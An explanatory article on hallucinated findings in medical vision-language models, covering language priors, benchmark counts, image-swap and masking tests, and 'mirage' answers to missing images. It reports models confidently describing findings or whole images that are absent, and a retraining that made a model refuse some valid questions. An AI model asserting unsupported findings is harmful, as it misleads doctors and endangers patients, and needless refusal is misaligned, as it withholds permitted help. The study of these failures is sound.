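# Why vision-language models report findings that are not in the medical image

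## What is a hallucinated finding, and how does a model produce a report?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. When asked to describe a chest X-ray, it writes a paragraph much like a radiologist's. The paragraph lists findings, meaning anything in the image worth noting, such as fluid around a lung, a broken rib, or a catheter. Radiologists are in short supply, and developers hope these models can write first drafts of reports for doctors to correct. The drafts read well, but some describe things that are not in the image.

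In a made-up example, a radiograph shows a heart of normal size, no fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), and a thin rim of air between the right lung and the chest wall (pneumothorax, or collapsed lung). The model writes: "Heart size is normal. There is a small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." The effusion is a hallucinated finding because the model reports it and the supplied image does not support it. The pneumothorax is a missed finding because the image shows it and the model does not report it. A doctor who trusted this draft might order another scan to look for the fluid and send the patient home with a collapsed lung.

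The word "supplied" matters because a model that receives a single image and writes "the effusion has shrunk since last week" may happen to be right about the patient, even though nothing in that image supports the claim.

Researchers rarely have a perfect account of what an image shows, so they compare the model's text with a reference report, which a radiologist wrote for the same study. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) presented *MAIRA-2*, a chest X-ray model from Microsoft, and RadFact, a scoring method that makes this comparison. A second language model checks each generated sentence against the reference report, which penalises hallucinations, and then each reference sentence against the generated report, which penalises omissions. On MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest radiographs and reports from a Boston hospital, 52.9% of MAIRA-2's sentences followed from the reference reports,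 and 48.2% of the reference sentences followed from MAIRA-2's reports.

The other 47% may include true findings, because RadFact fails any sentence about something the reference report does not mention. A remark about worn vertebrae, for example, counts as wrong if the radiologist did not mention the spine. On a different dataset, where RadFact confirmed 74% of the sentences, a thoracic radiologist reviewed twenty of the model's reports and accepted 123 of 135 sentences as written. This was one reader and a small sample, and a person correcting a draft may be lenient. Even at that rate, errors add up over a whole report, and only six of the twenty needed no correction. Fifteen of the 25 corrections were for something the model had left out.

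### From the file to the report

MAIRA-2 is a convenient example of how a model produces a report. The hospital stores a radiograph as a DICOM file, a medical format that holds the pixel values, usually with more grey levels than an ordinary picture, together with data about the examination. Bannur and colleagues shrink the image until its shorter side measures 518 pixels, stretch the values so that the darkest pixel becomes 0 and the brightest 255, save the result as a PNG and cut out the central square. Other groups prepare images differently. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, also redistributed the grey values to raise the contrast and then compressed the pictures as JPEGs, so two models trained on the same patients may receive rather different pictures. Those JPEGs average 2500 × 3056 pixels, according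 to *ISLE* (2023), a paper on software for streaming medical images, so a 518-pixel square keeps only a small part of their detail.

The software then cuts the square into 37 rows of 37 patches, or 1,369 in total, each 14 × 14 pixels. A network called the vision encoder produces a list of numbers describing each patch. A small network called the projector (Bannur and colleagues call it an adapter) then converts each list into the format in which the language model represents words. The language model handles each converted list, called a visual token, as if it were a word.

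A model's designers choose how many tokens represent an image. The model in *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) turns a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 tokens. MedGemma, Google's open medical model, takes in a larger image of 896 × 896 pixels (*MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025) but passes on only 256 tokens (*MedGemma vs GPT-4*, 2025).

In MAIRA-2 the visual tokens sit in the middle of ordinary text. The prompt contains an instruction, the reason for the examination and, where they exist, the previous image and report. From all this the language model computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every word or piece of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on structured chest X-ray reports, describes the same procedure. With v for the visual tokens, u for the prompt and w₁, w₂,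 w₃ for the words of the report, it comes to

P(report) = P(w₁ | v, u) × P(w₂ | v, u, w₁) × P(w₃ | v, u, w₁, w₂) × …

Every factor in the formula depends on both the image and the text so far, but the formula does not fix how much each one counts. Once the report reads "There is a small left pleural", the word "effusion" is close to certain whatever the image looks like. A model's language prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible next words given the text alone.

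The model learns this prior during training. Bannur and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained the projector and the language model on 510,848 examples, each time raising the probability of the words the radiologist had written. This training gives the same credit for a correct word whether the model predicted it from the prior or from the image.

### How an encoder learns

The encoder has usually had its own training before any of this, and two methods dominate.

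Contrastive training uses images paired with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, applied it to 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and named the result CLIP. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible image-caption pairings, of which N are real. Training makes the two lists more similar for real pairs and less similar for the N² − N false ones. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768, each step compares the real pairs with about a billion false ones. CLIP simplifies an earlier system, ConVIRT, whose developers worked on medical images. Training rewards the networks for capturing whatever helps tell one caption from another, but it doesn't directly reward them for capturing details that no caption mentions.

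Self-supervised training uses no text. In the DINO family of methods, two copies of a network receive different crops of the same image, and one copy learns to reproduce the other's output, which requires it to learn structure that the crops share. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024) introduced RAD-DINO, a version for radiology, and Bannur and colleagues retrained it on about 1.4 million chest radiographs to serve as MAIRA-2's encoder. Radiologists' reporting habits cannot shape such an encoder, because it is trained without reports. But the training doesn't use diagnostic labels either, so it doesn't ensure that the encoder keeps the small details that matter to a diagnosis.

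### Expectation and evidence

A short piece of probability theory, Bayes' rule, shows how a language prior and an image combine:

odds after seeing the image = odds before × likelihood ratio of the image evidence

The odds of a finding are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an appearance in the image supports the finding. It is the frequency of that appearance in patients with the finding divided by its frequency in patients without it. A shadow that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

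Suppose a model assigns one finding a 40% prior probability of appearing in a report and another a 2% prior probability. The common finding starts at odds of 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 6.7, a probability of 87%. The rare finding starts at odds of 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.020, and the same evidence raises them only to 0.20, a probability of 17%.

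| Likelihood ratio of the image evidence | Finding expected in 40% of reports | Finding expected in 2% of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 40% | 2% |
| 2 | 57% | 4% |
| 10 | 87% | 17% |
| 50 | 97% | 51% |

The percentages are illustrative, but real collections contain gaps of this size. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that reads reports and marks 14 kinds of observation as present, absent, uncertain or unmentioned. In the paper's Stanford collection, the program marked pleural effusion as present in 40.3% of studies and pneumonia in 2.4%.

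Suppose a model reports a finding whenever its probability passes 50%. The common finding needs only a likelihood ratio above 1.5, so the model will report it from a faint, ambiguous shadow, even though many patients with such a shadow don't have the finding. The rare finding needs a ratio above 49, so the model will leave it out when the evidence is only moderately good, even in patients who have it.

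The results are worse if the model writes each finding at its expected rate without using the image. Out of 1,000 patients, 400 have the common finding, and the model states it in 400 reports regardless of who has it. About 240 of those statements are false. The rare finding leads to about 20 false statements, but the model misses 98% of the patients who have it, compared with 60% for the common one.

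Radiologists also rely on priors, and this reduces errors over many patients as long as the prior fits those patients. Relying on a prior becomes a problem when it comes from a different population, or when so little of the image reaches the language model that the likelihood ratio stays near 1. Text-side causes of hallucination affect the prior odds, while vision-side causes affect the likelihood ratio. Language models don't literally carry out this calculation, and their outputs can deviate from it in either direction.

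### How often models invent and miss findings

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) is one of the larger counts of hallucinated findings. It tested six models on 856 frontal chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, for a total of 15,408 evaluations. Each model had three tasks per image: describe all findings, answer a yes/no question about one finding, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that might explain the image). Five of the models write free text. The sixth, BiomedCLIP, only matches the image against a list of labels, so it is not a vision-language model in the sense used here. A keyword program compared every answer with the labels extracted from the radiologist's report.

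Between 61.9% and 82.3% of outputs contained an error, depending on the model. Wang and Li call all of these errors hallucinations, but they include both invented and missed findings. The 153 normal radiographs have no labelled findings to miss, so the errors the program counts there are invented findings.

| Model | All images: an invented or missed finding | Normal images: an invented finding |
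|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 7.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 89.1% |
| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 43.4% |

Part of this comes from the questions, because asking for a differential diagnosis of a healthy chest invites speculation. That prompt produced errors in 96.5% to 98.8% of the free-text models' answers, compared with 20.8% to 65.0% for the yes/no questions. Answering habits also affect the rates. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT tended to answer "yes" whatever the question, while Qwen2-VL tended to answer "no". On a normal image, every "yes" reports a finding that isn't there. The rates are per answer, so a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. They also describe only models from 2023 to 2025, and the open ones are small.

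The errors follow the pattern that the odds formula predicts. The models most often invented lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%), which are all common in the reports. They most often missed a widened central chest shadow (79.8%), fractures (75.0%) and pneumothorax (71.2%), which are rarer. Wang and Li attribute this to the frequencies the models learned in training.

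That may be right, but the count doesn't prove it. Fractures and small pneumothoraces are also thin and faint, so a model that received a blurred picture would miss them whatever its prior. The sample had only 18 fractures and 21 pneumothoraces. The figure for the widened central shadow is even less reliable. Johnson and colleagues had a radiologist check the label extraction on 687 reports, and only 37.5% of the mentions extracted for that finding were correct, so some of the findings counted as missed were probably never in the reports.

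### Sorting errors by cause

Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues (2025), in *MedHEval*, tried to explain errors as well as count them. They wrote 15,976 questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans, tested eleven models, and sorted the hallucinations by three causes. In visual misinterpretation, the model misreads the image, as when it reports an enlarged heart, 16 cm across, that the radiograph does not show. In knowledge deficiency, the model reads the image correctly but relies on false medical knowledge, as when it suggests asthma as a possible cause of a patch of consolidated lung. In context misalignment, the model disregards the patient's history, such as a recent pneumonia that would explain the consolidation.

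The categories are sensible, but Chang and colleagues assign a cause to each error based on the set of questions in which it occurred. They count a wrong answer to a knowledge question as a gap in knowledge, although the model may not have recognised the consolidation. For the context questions, they "hypothesize" that the model understands the image. Their sample question states what the X-ray shows, so a model could answer it without using the image.

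Their trials of remedies offer some mixed, indirect evidence. A method called PAI, which makes the language model attend more to the visual tokens, raised the accuracy of the model LLaVA-Med on visual questions about chest X-rays from 69.8% to 72.6%. It did not help LLaVA-Med with closed-ended knowledge questions, which is what one would expect if those errors had another source. But it slightly lowered the hallucination score on open-ended knowledge questions, from 1.92 to 1.76 on a scale of 0 to 5.

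The text of a report doesn't show whether the model invented an effusion because it habitually uses that wording or because it misread a shadow in the image. To find out, an experimenter has to change one suspected cause, for instance by removing the image or replacing it with another patient's, and check whether the report still mentions the effusion.

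## How can a test show whether an answer came from the image?

If a test asks "Is pneumonia present?" only about patients who have pneumonia, a program that always prints "Yes" gets full marks. MS-CXR, a collection of chest radiographs on which radiologists drew boxes around findings, produces this kind of test because the boxes mark only findings that are present.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used MedGemma-27B, which can take images, as a text-only control by giving it 452 questions from this collection without the radiographs. It scored 91.8%, which was 4.5 percentage points higher than Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model that did receive the radiographs.

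The obvious fix is to include patients without the finding. On 1,400 questions, 650 with the correct answer Yes and 750 with No, the same control scored 46.4%, which is worse than the 53.6% from always answering No. Researchers can also report balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity (the share of present findings that the model confirms) and specificity (the share of absent findings that it rules out). Giving the same answer every time scores 50% on this measure.

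If a test asks about each finding in the same words for patients who have it and patients who don't, a balanced accuracy clearly above 50% shows that the image contributed something, but not which answers depended on it. A model can score 50% either by repeating one answer or by changing its answers haphazardly.

Questions with more text in them are harder to balance. Lotfinia and colleagues also asked whether each of 696 sentences from ReXErr described the radiograph. ReXErr is a collection of report sentences, most of which contain a deliberately inserted error, and the right answer was No for 576 of the 696. Gemma-4-26B and another general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-32B, beat the text-only control by almost 29 points in accuracy, but by less than one point in balanced accuracy. Almost all of their lead in accuracy came from answering No more often.

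### Eight systems and 2,548 questions

These questions belong to an audit of eight systems, all with downloadable weights. Five are vision-language models: Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B, which are general-purpose, and MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B, which are medical. Two are text-only controls, MedGemma-27B and DeepSeek-R1-7B. The eighth is a vision-only reference. It consists of the RAD-DINO encoder and, for each finding, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal numbers. It never receives the question. (An earlier version of the paper had nine systems and different numbers, and these still circulate.)

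The 2,548 questions all take a Yes or No answer, and the vision-language models received the radiographs at 224 × 224 pixels. The text-only MedGemma-27B scored 55.3% overall. Three of the vision-language models scored higher: MedGemma-1.5-4B (58.2%), Qwen3-VL-32B (65.0%) and Gemma-4-26B (68.8%). The other two, Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%) and LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%), scored lower than the text-only model even though they had the image.

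The control's score of 55.3% is slightly inflated because it leaves out 251 report sentences for which the control asked for the image instead of answering. Counting those as errors lowers the score to 49.8%, which is below the 52.0% that always answering No would score, but still above both vision-language models. The two models' low scores don't show whether they ignored the radiographs or misread them. To find out, Lotfinia and colleagues kept each question fixed and changed only the image.

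### Removing the image

The simplest test is to remove the radiograph and count how many questions the model still answers correctly. Lotfinia and colleagues did this by sending the question with no image, with one fixed picture of random grey noise, and with one photograph of a cat.

Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B responded to the noise and the cat in the same way. Whenever they answered a question about whether a finding was present, they said No. They therefore kept between 25.1% and 41.3% of their correct answers, the ones where No was already right. Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer, and for 1,562 of the cat displays it wrote "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

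With no image at all, Gemma declined every one of these questions, while Qwen answered Yes to 30.5% of them and kept 64.3% of its correct answers. Qwen would seem to need the radiograph for about a third of its correct answers by this test, and for a much larger share by the noise test. Neither figure describes how Qwen uses a radiograph when it has one, because both depend on its default answer when there is nothing to read and on how often that default is right.

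*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty with other kinds of image. The study used 400 questions about pathology slides, radiology images and figures from medical papers to compare the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a version trained further on medical image questions.

| Image supplied | Original model | Version with further training |
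|---|---|---|
| The real image | 56.5% | 58.8% |
| A uniform grey picture | 43.5% | 46.3% |
| None | 34.5% | 54.8% |

Both models lose about 13 points when a grey picture replaces the image, so by this test they seem to rely on images equally. When the image is left out entirely, the original model loses 22 points and the retrained version only 4. The sample is small, with 100 questions from each of four sets, but the result clearly depends on which kind of blank the test uses.

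If a model gives the same answer after the image is removed, it can produce that answer without the image, though it may still have used the image when it had one. A changed answer shows that the image made a difference, but the model could be responding only to the fact that the image is a radiograph rather than, for example, a photo of a cat. Some models even describe images that nobody supplied, which the next section covers.

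### Swapping in another patient

Swapping in another patient's image avoids the problem with a blank image, because the model still receives an ordinary chest radiograph. Lotfinia and colleagues used two swaps. The same-label swap replaces the radiograph of a patient who has a pneumothorax with that of another patient who has one. The opposite-label swap replaces it with the radiograph of a patient who doesn't. The wording of the question stays the same, so the language prior does too.

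From the answers that were correct on the original radiograph, they calculated three percentages:

UAR = correct answers that stay the same under the same-label swap

OFR = correct answers that change under the opposite-label swap

SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR)

A high unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) could come from a model that reads both radiographs correctly or from one that reads neither. A model could also get a high opposite-label flip rate (OFR) either by following the finding or by changing its answers at random. The swap specificity premium (SSP) subtracts the changes that occur even when the label stays the same.

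Gemma-4-26B has a UAR of 77.7, so 22.3% of its correct answers changed even though the new patient had the same label. Subtracting this from its OFR of 53.6 gives 31.3. The published SSP is 30.9 because Lotfinia and colleagues calculated it only on the 1,180 cases that Gemma answered under both swaps.

A perfect reader would have a UAR and an OFR of 100, and so an SSP of 100. A model that always answers Yes has a UAR of 100 and an OFR of 0, and one that answers by coin toss has 50 for each. Both models have an SSP of 0.

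Each case has one replacement image with the finding and one without, so the replacements form a balanced test of their own. An answer is correct if it stays the same for the same-label replacement or changes for the opposite-label one. SSP equals sensitivity plus specificity on this test, minus 100. Gemma's SSP of 30.9 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 65%, so a model can meet the test for using the image and still identify findings rather poorly.

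| System | Receives | UAR | OFR | SSP | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only reference | Image | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | Uses image |
| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | Uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | Uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | Uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores image |
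| MedGemma-27B, text only | Question | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores image |

Lotfinia and colleagues decided how to classify systems before they ran the opposite-label swap. They classified a system as using the image if the 95% confidence interval of its SSP lay above zero, as ignoring the image if no correct answer changed under either swap, and as unstable otherwise. The two text-only controls ignore the image by design.

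LLaVA-Med-7B received every radiograph but said Yes to all 2,513 questions that it answered. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label changed and 13.6% when it didn't, so its changes were almost unrelated to the finding. It answered Yes to only 8.4% of the questions about whether a finding was present.

The two models have nearly the same overall accuracy but make opposite errors. LLaVA-Med-7B confirms every finding it is asked about, whether or not it is present, while Mistral mostly misses findings. The software may have contributed to both results. Lotfinia and colleagues ran Mistral in its compressed 4-bit release and LLaVA-Med in a converted format, and they compared neither with the reference implementation. When they shortened the prompt, LLaVA-Med mostly returned nothing.

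Each of the eight systems fell into the same category as before when tested on a second hospital's images, using 1,380 questions about radiographs from the Stanford collection CheXpert. This result was certain for the two text-only controls. The four image users had SSPs between 26.3 and 51.5, and Mistral had an SSP of 0.8.

A model can use the image in general but make little use of it for the finding a doctor cares about. When the label changed, the four image-using models changed between 66.7% and 91.6% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation, but three of them changed only 2.3% to 5.7% of those about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

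### What a swap leaves open

An answer that follows the label depends on something in the image, but not necessarily on the finding. Patients with a pneumothorax often have a chest drain, and a model could answer from the drain. Sicker patients are more often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, which produces a different view. Lotfinia and colleagues controlled for the view by restricting the analysis to 680 questions where the original and both replacement images had the same view. The image users' SSPs fell but stayed above zero, at 16.1 to 33.5. The researchers did not match the radiographs for drains or other findings.

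The choice of replacement image can also weaken a swap test. Zafar and colleagues replaced each image with one that a CLIP model rated as very similar. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical questions, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones, but they give no table to support these figures. Apart from similarity, their selection rule requires only that the two items have different recorded answers, which may be answers to different questions. The replacement could therefore still support the original answer, in which case the model was right not to change it.

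Text in the prompt also affects how often answers change with the image. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested MedGemma-27B on 3,199 cases from 293 MIMIC-CXR patients. They asked 14 questions per case and swapped the radiograph, both with and without the original radiology report in the prompt. Swapping the image changed 20.94% of the answers without the report, but only 4.26% with it.

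Low rates are unsurprising in this design, because the replacement usually came from the same patient and the label of the finding changed in only about a fifth of the trials. The difference between the two rates is more informative, because the images and questions were identical for both. When a report was available, the model mostly answered from it, and a warning that the report might be wrong made no clear difference.

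Whether a model should rely on the text of a report depends on the task. A model that summarises a patient's record should use the report. But MAIRA-2 and similar models receive an earlier report when they draft a new one, and a finding copied from the earlier report may no longer be in the new image. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues note that swapping the whole image measures how sensitive an answer is to the image, not whether the answer depends on the finding in question.

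### Covering the finding

The boxes that radiologists drew around findings in MS-CXR allow a more local test. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the box and counted how many correct Yes answers changed. They then blacked out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, either in the farthest corner of the image or at a matched position, usually the mirrored location on the other side of the chest. If the answers depend on the finding, covering the finding should change more of them than covering another area.

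| System | Finding covered | Corner covered | Matched position covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Vision-only reference | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |

*Share of correct answers that changed.*

For all four models that use the image, covering the finding with a black rectangle changed the answer more often than covering a matched position. The difference was only 4 points for Qwen3-VL-32B, so much of its response was to the rectangle and not to the loss of the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B changed no answers, as expected, and Mistral gave too few Yes answers (25) for a useful figure.

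The matched mask, which mirrors the first, is a better comparison than a mask over an empty corner, because the corner contains little that the model could use. But fluid often appears in both lungs, and then the matched mask also covers some of the evidence.

Even for MedGemma-1.5-4B, two thirds of the correct answers stayed correct when a black rectangle covered the box that radiologists had drawn around the finding. Some of these answers may still have come from the image, because a finding can extend beyond its box. In 176 of the 452 cases, the radiologists had drawn several boxes for the same finding, and the mask covered only one of them. The boxes are also rough. When two radiologists judged a sample of 120, one accepted 58 as covering the main location of the finding, and the other accepted 47.

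The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same system. The vision-only reference had the highest SSP of all eight systems, so its answers followed the label best, but its output hardly changed when a small rectangle removed the finding. It classifies each radiograph from a single list of numbers that summarises the whole image. It probably relies on broad features of the image or on things that accompany the finding, and the rectangle removes little of either.

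A high stated probability does not show that a model's answer depends on the finding. Gemma-4-26B gave its correct answers an average probability of 97.9% when covering the finding changed them and 99.7% when it didn't. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 82.3% and 93.5%. Some of this difference is expected, because any disturbance is more likely to change an answer the model barely favoured. Still, a hospital that kept only the confident answers would not be selecting the ones that depend on the marked region. The systems' average confidence in their wrong answers was also high, between 80.7% and 98.0%.

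### Radiologists on the same images

Two of the three radiologists in the audit read 200 cases, half with the finding and half without. They also read masked versions of the 100 cases with the finding, and were told to judge from the rest of the image if a rectangle covered the important part. When the finding was covered, one radiologist changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. The three vision-language models that use the image fell between them, at 20.5% to 27.7%. Both radiologists had obviously looked at the radiographs, so a low figure on this test doesn't by itself show that a model ignores the image.

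On the unmasked images, the radiologists were correct 86.0% and 82.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% to 73.0% for the eight systems. The gap came mainly from patients without the finding. The four systems that used the images wrongly answered Yes for 40% to 49% of these patients, while the radiologists, judging by their scores, did so for 14% and 26%. Among patients who had the finding, those four systems correctly answered Yes for 73% to 95%, and the radiologists for 86% and 90%.

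The systems that use the image still often report absent findings when asked about them by name, and they miss present findings about as often as the radiologists do. However, the systems were at a disadvantage because they received images of only 224 × 224 pixels, while the radiologists had 512 × 512. A program also extracted the labels from reports, so some findings labeled absent may have been visible. The two radiologists gave the same answer in only 81% of cases.

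A harder set of 80 cases also shows that high accuracy doesn't prove an answer came from the image. The three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% because it always answers Yes and every patient in the set had the finding.

### When the output is a report

One-word answers make these tests easy to score, but most developers don't want to use the models that way. The test question names a finding and the model only has to confirm or reject it, whereas in a report the model has to bring up the finding unprompted. Wang and Li counted hallucinations and found very different error rates for yes/no questions and open ones. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that models may use the image differently when writing reports, which they didn't test.

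The same interventions can work on free text. A tester can supply a different image, generate the report again and check which statements remain. But a statement can remain because it is also true of the new image. "The trachea is centred" is correct for most patients, so a model that writes it will usually be right whether or not it used the image.

This objection only partly applies to the opposite-label swap, because the new patient's label contradicts the old answer. If the labels are correct and the model doesn't change its answer, the answer is now wrong. With a mask or a same-label swap, an unchanged answer isn't necessarily wrong.

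Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, examined how much can be learned about a single statement from whether it persists when the image is altered. Their method, CLEAR, splits a generated report into short clinical phrases and uses MAIRA-2 to find the region that each phrase refers to. It blurs that region, has the original model generate a new report, and looks for the most similar phrase in it. CLEAR records how similar the two phrases are and whether a negation or an expression of doubt has changed. A separate image-text model scores how well the phrase fits the image before and after the blurring. A small classifier uses these measurements to estimate the risk that the phrase is a hallucination.

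Zou and colleagues measured the probability that a hallucinated phrase receives a higher risk score than a supported one, where guessing gives 50%. For reports, comparing the two texts alone gave 70.9%, and the image-text scores alone gave 65.5%. Combining them gave 72.0%, and rescaling the scores for each model and dataset raised this to 75.1%. The researchers conclude that persistence helps somewhat in identifying hallucinations but doesn't reliably separate them from valid statements that also stay the same, such as normal findings, negations and stock phrases.

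If a phrase stays in the report after part of the image is blurred, this indicates that the phrase didn't depend on that part. It doesn't establish that the phrase is a hallucination, which is a phrase the image doesn't support. A model can produce the same phrase out of habit whether or not it is true of the patient. An experimenter can detect the habit by comparing many patients, but needs to know what a particular image shows before calling the phrase false.

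For the public datasets, Zou and colleagues labeled each phrase by having two language models compare it with the reference report, and kept the label only when the two results matched. Any error or omission in the report would carry over into the labels and could affect the percentages. They also built a cleaner set of 200 phrases, half of them supported and half altered in one respect, such as changing left to right, and had two clinicians review it. CLEAR reached 80.1% on the report phrases in that set.

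In the evaluation of CLEAR, "hallucination" has a broader meaning than usual. If a patient has an effusion and the model writes "no pleural effusion", the sentence counts as a hallucination, even though the model missed a finding rather than invented one. Phrases that deny a finding or call something normal made up 79.6% of CLEAR's false alarms and 87.4% of the hallucinations it failed to flag.

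## What do models describe when the image is missing or unusual?

When asked to interpret a chest X-ray that had not been attached, GPT-5 wrote a report describing a normal heart, clear lungs and no effusion. When asked which tissue a pathology slide showed, also with no slide attached, it answered kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and described its branching fibres.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) collected these answers at Stanford. In *Mirage*, they call an answer a mirage if it describes an image that nobody supplied and expresses no doubt. Any disease named in a mirage is an invented finding.

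The study provides good evidence that models fail to detect when an image is missing, and that many answers can be inferred from the wording of the test questions. It provides much less evidence that models ignore an image they do receive, although readers could easily interpret its results that way.

### Questions about images that nobody attached

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0 to measure how often this happens. It contains 200 questions about images that don't exist, ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays and skin lesions to licence plates and floor plans. The models received only the question, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither. It averaged over 60% for models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini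 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Small additions to the prompt raised the rate at which models described missing images. With a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate reached 90% to 100% for most models. The line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised it. The companies' own chat applications detected a missing image more often than the programming interfaces did, but adding that line removed the difference. Hospital software that sends the same instructions with every request could include such a line even when the upload has failed.

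*Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI's August 2025 announcement, gives a much lower figure. When OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, GPT-5 with extended reasoning still answered confidently 9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the older model o3. The Phantom-0 average also includes GPT-5, so a low rate on one set of questions doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

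### A bias towards disease

Asadi and colleagues also looked at what the invented images contained. They asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times about each of five images that did not exist: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. "Normal" and refusals or empty answers were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Common diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

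With no image, the answers come from the language prior alone, so the 200 repeats sample it directly, but only for one model and one prompt. The prompt referred to an attachment and included a request for a "final diagnosis" of "my" image, and this wording may itself make the model more likely to answer with a disease. The test also can't measure how much of the bias would remain with a real image.

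### Blank and unrelated pictures

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, ran a similar test that included newer models. They used ten sets of questions, half of them medical or biological, and paired each question with four pictures: the correct one, another from the same field, one from a different field, and a black one. A model should decline to answer with the last three. The published mirage rates are calculated over all four pictures, so they can't exceed 75%. Multiplying them by 4/3 gives the share of unsuitable pictures that the model accepted.

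| Model | Question asked plainly | Model told to classify the picture as well |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |

*Share of black or unrelated pictures that the model treated as suitable.*

These models often identified unsuitable images when prompted to check, but rarely flagged them otherwise. The version labels may be unreliable, because another table in the same paper lists Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 instead of the newer models.

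The figures for plain questions are probably too high as well. The judge was given only the answer, so it could count a correct description of the unrelated picture as a mirage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge of this kind with human labels on 420 answers. Of the answers the judge flagged, people labeled only about 48% as mirages. This problem affects Phantom-0 less, because the model is given no image that it could describe correctly.

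### Why a model answers anyway

Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to training. For a question Q with an image V and a correct answer A, they compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in their average training error is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is the uncertainty about the answer given what follows the bar. If the answer to some question is Yes in 90% of cases, the uncertainty before seeing the image is only 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if Yes and No are equally common. The image can remove no more uncertainty than there is, so training gives little reward for using it on predictable questions.

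Training also pairs every question with its matching image, so the model never learns what to do without one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had the image most likely to accompany the question. People tend to ask about images that show something noteworthy, which would explain the bias towards disease.

They tested the part about missing examples by retraining Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older open model. Before retraining, it produced mirages for 44.7% of black and unrelated pictures. Further training on ordinary examples alone raised this to 96.4%. When the training also included black pictures with a refusal as the correct answer, mirages for black pictures disappeared, but the rate for unrelated pictures from the same field was still 91.6%. Adding unrelated pictures to the training as well reduced the overall rate to 6.1%.

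So whether a model notices an unsuitable image depends heavily on whether its training included examples of such images. Training on these examples also made the model decline to answer 22.2% of questions that had the correct image, up from 1.6%. The experiment didn't test whether noteworthy training images cause the bias towards disease.

### How much the question gives away

To measure how much accuracy remains without images, Asadi and colleagues calculate a mirage score:

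mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

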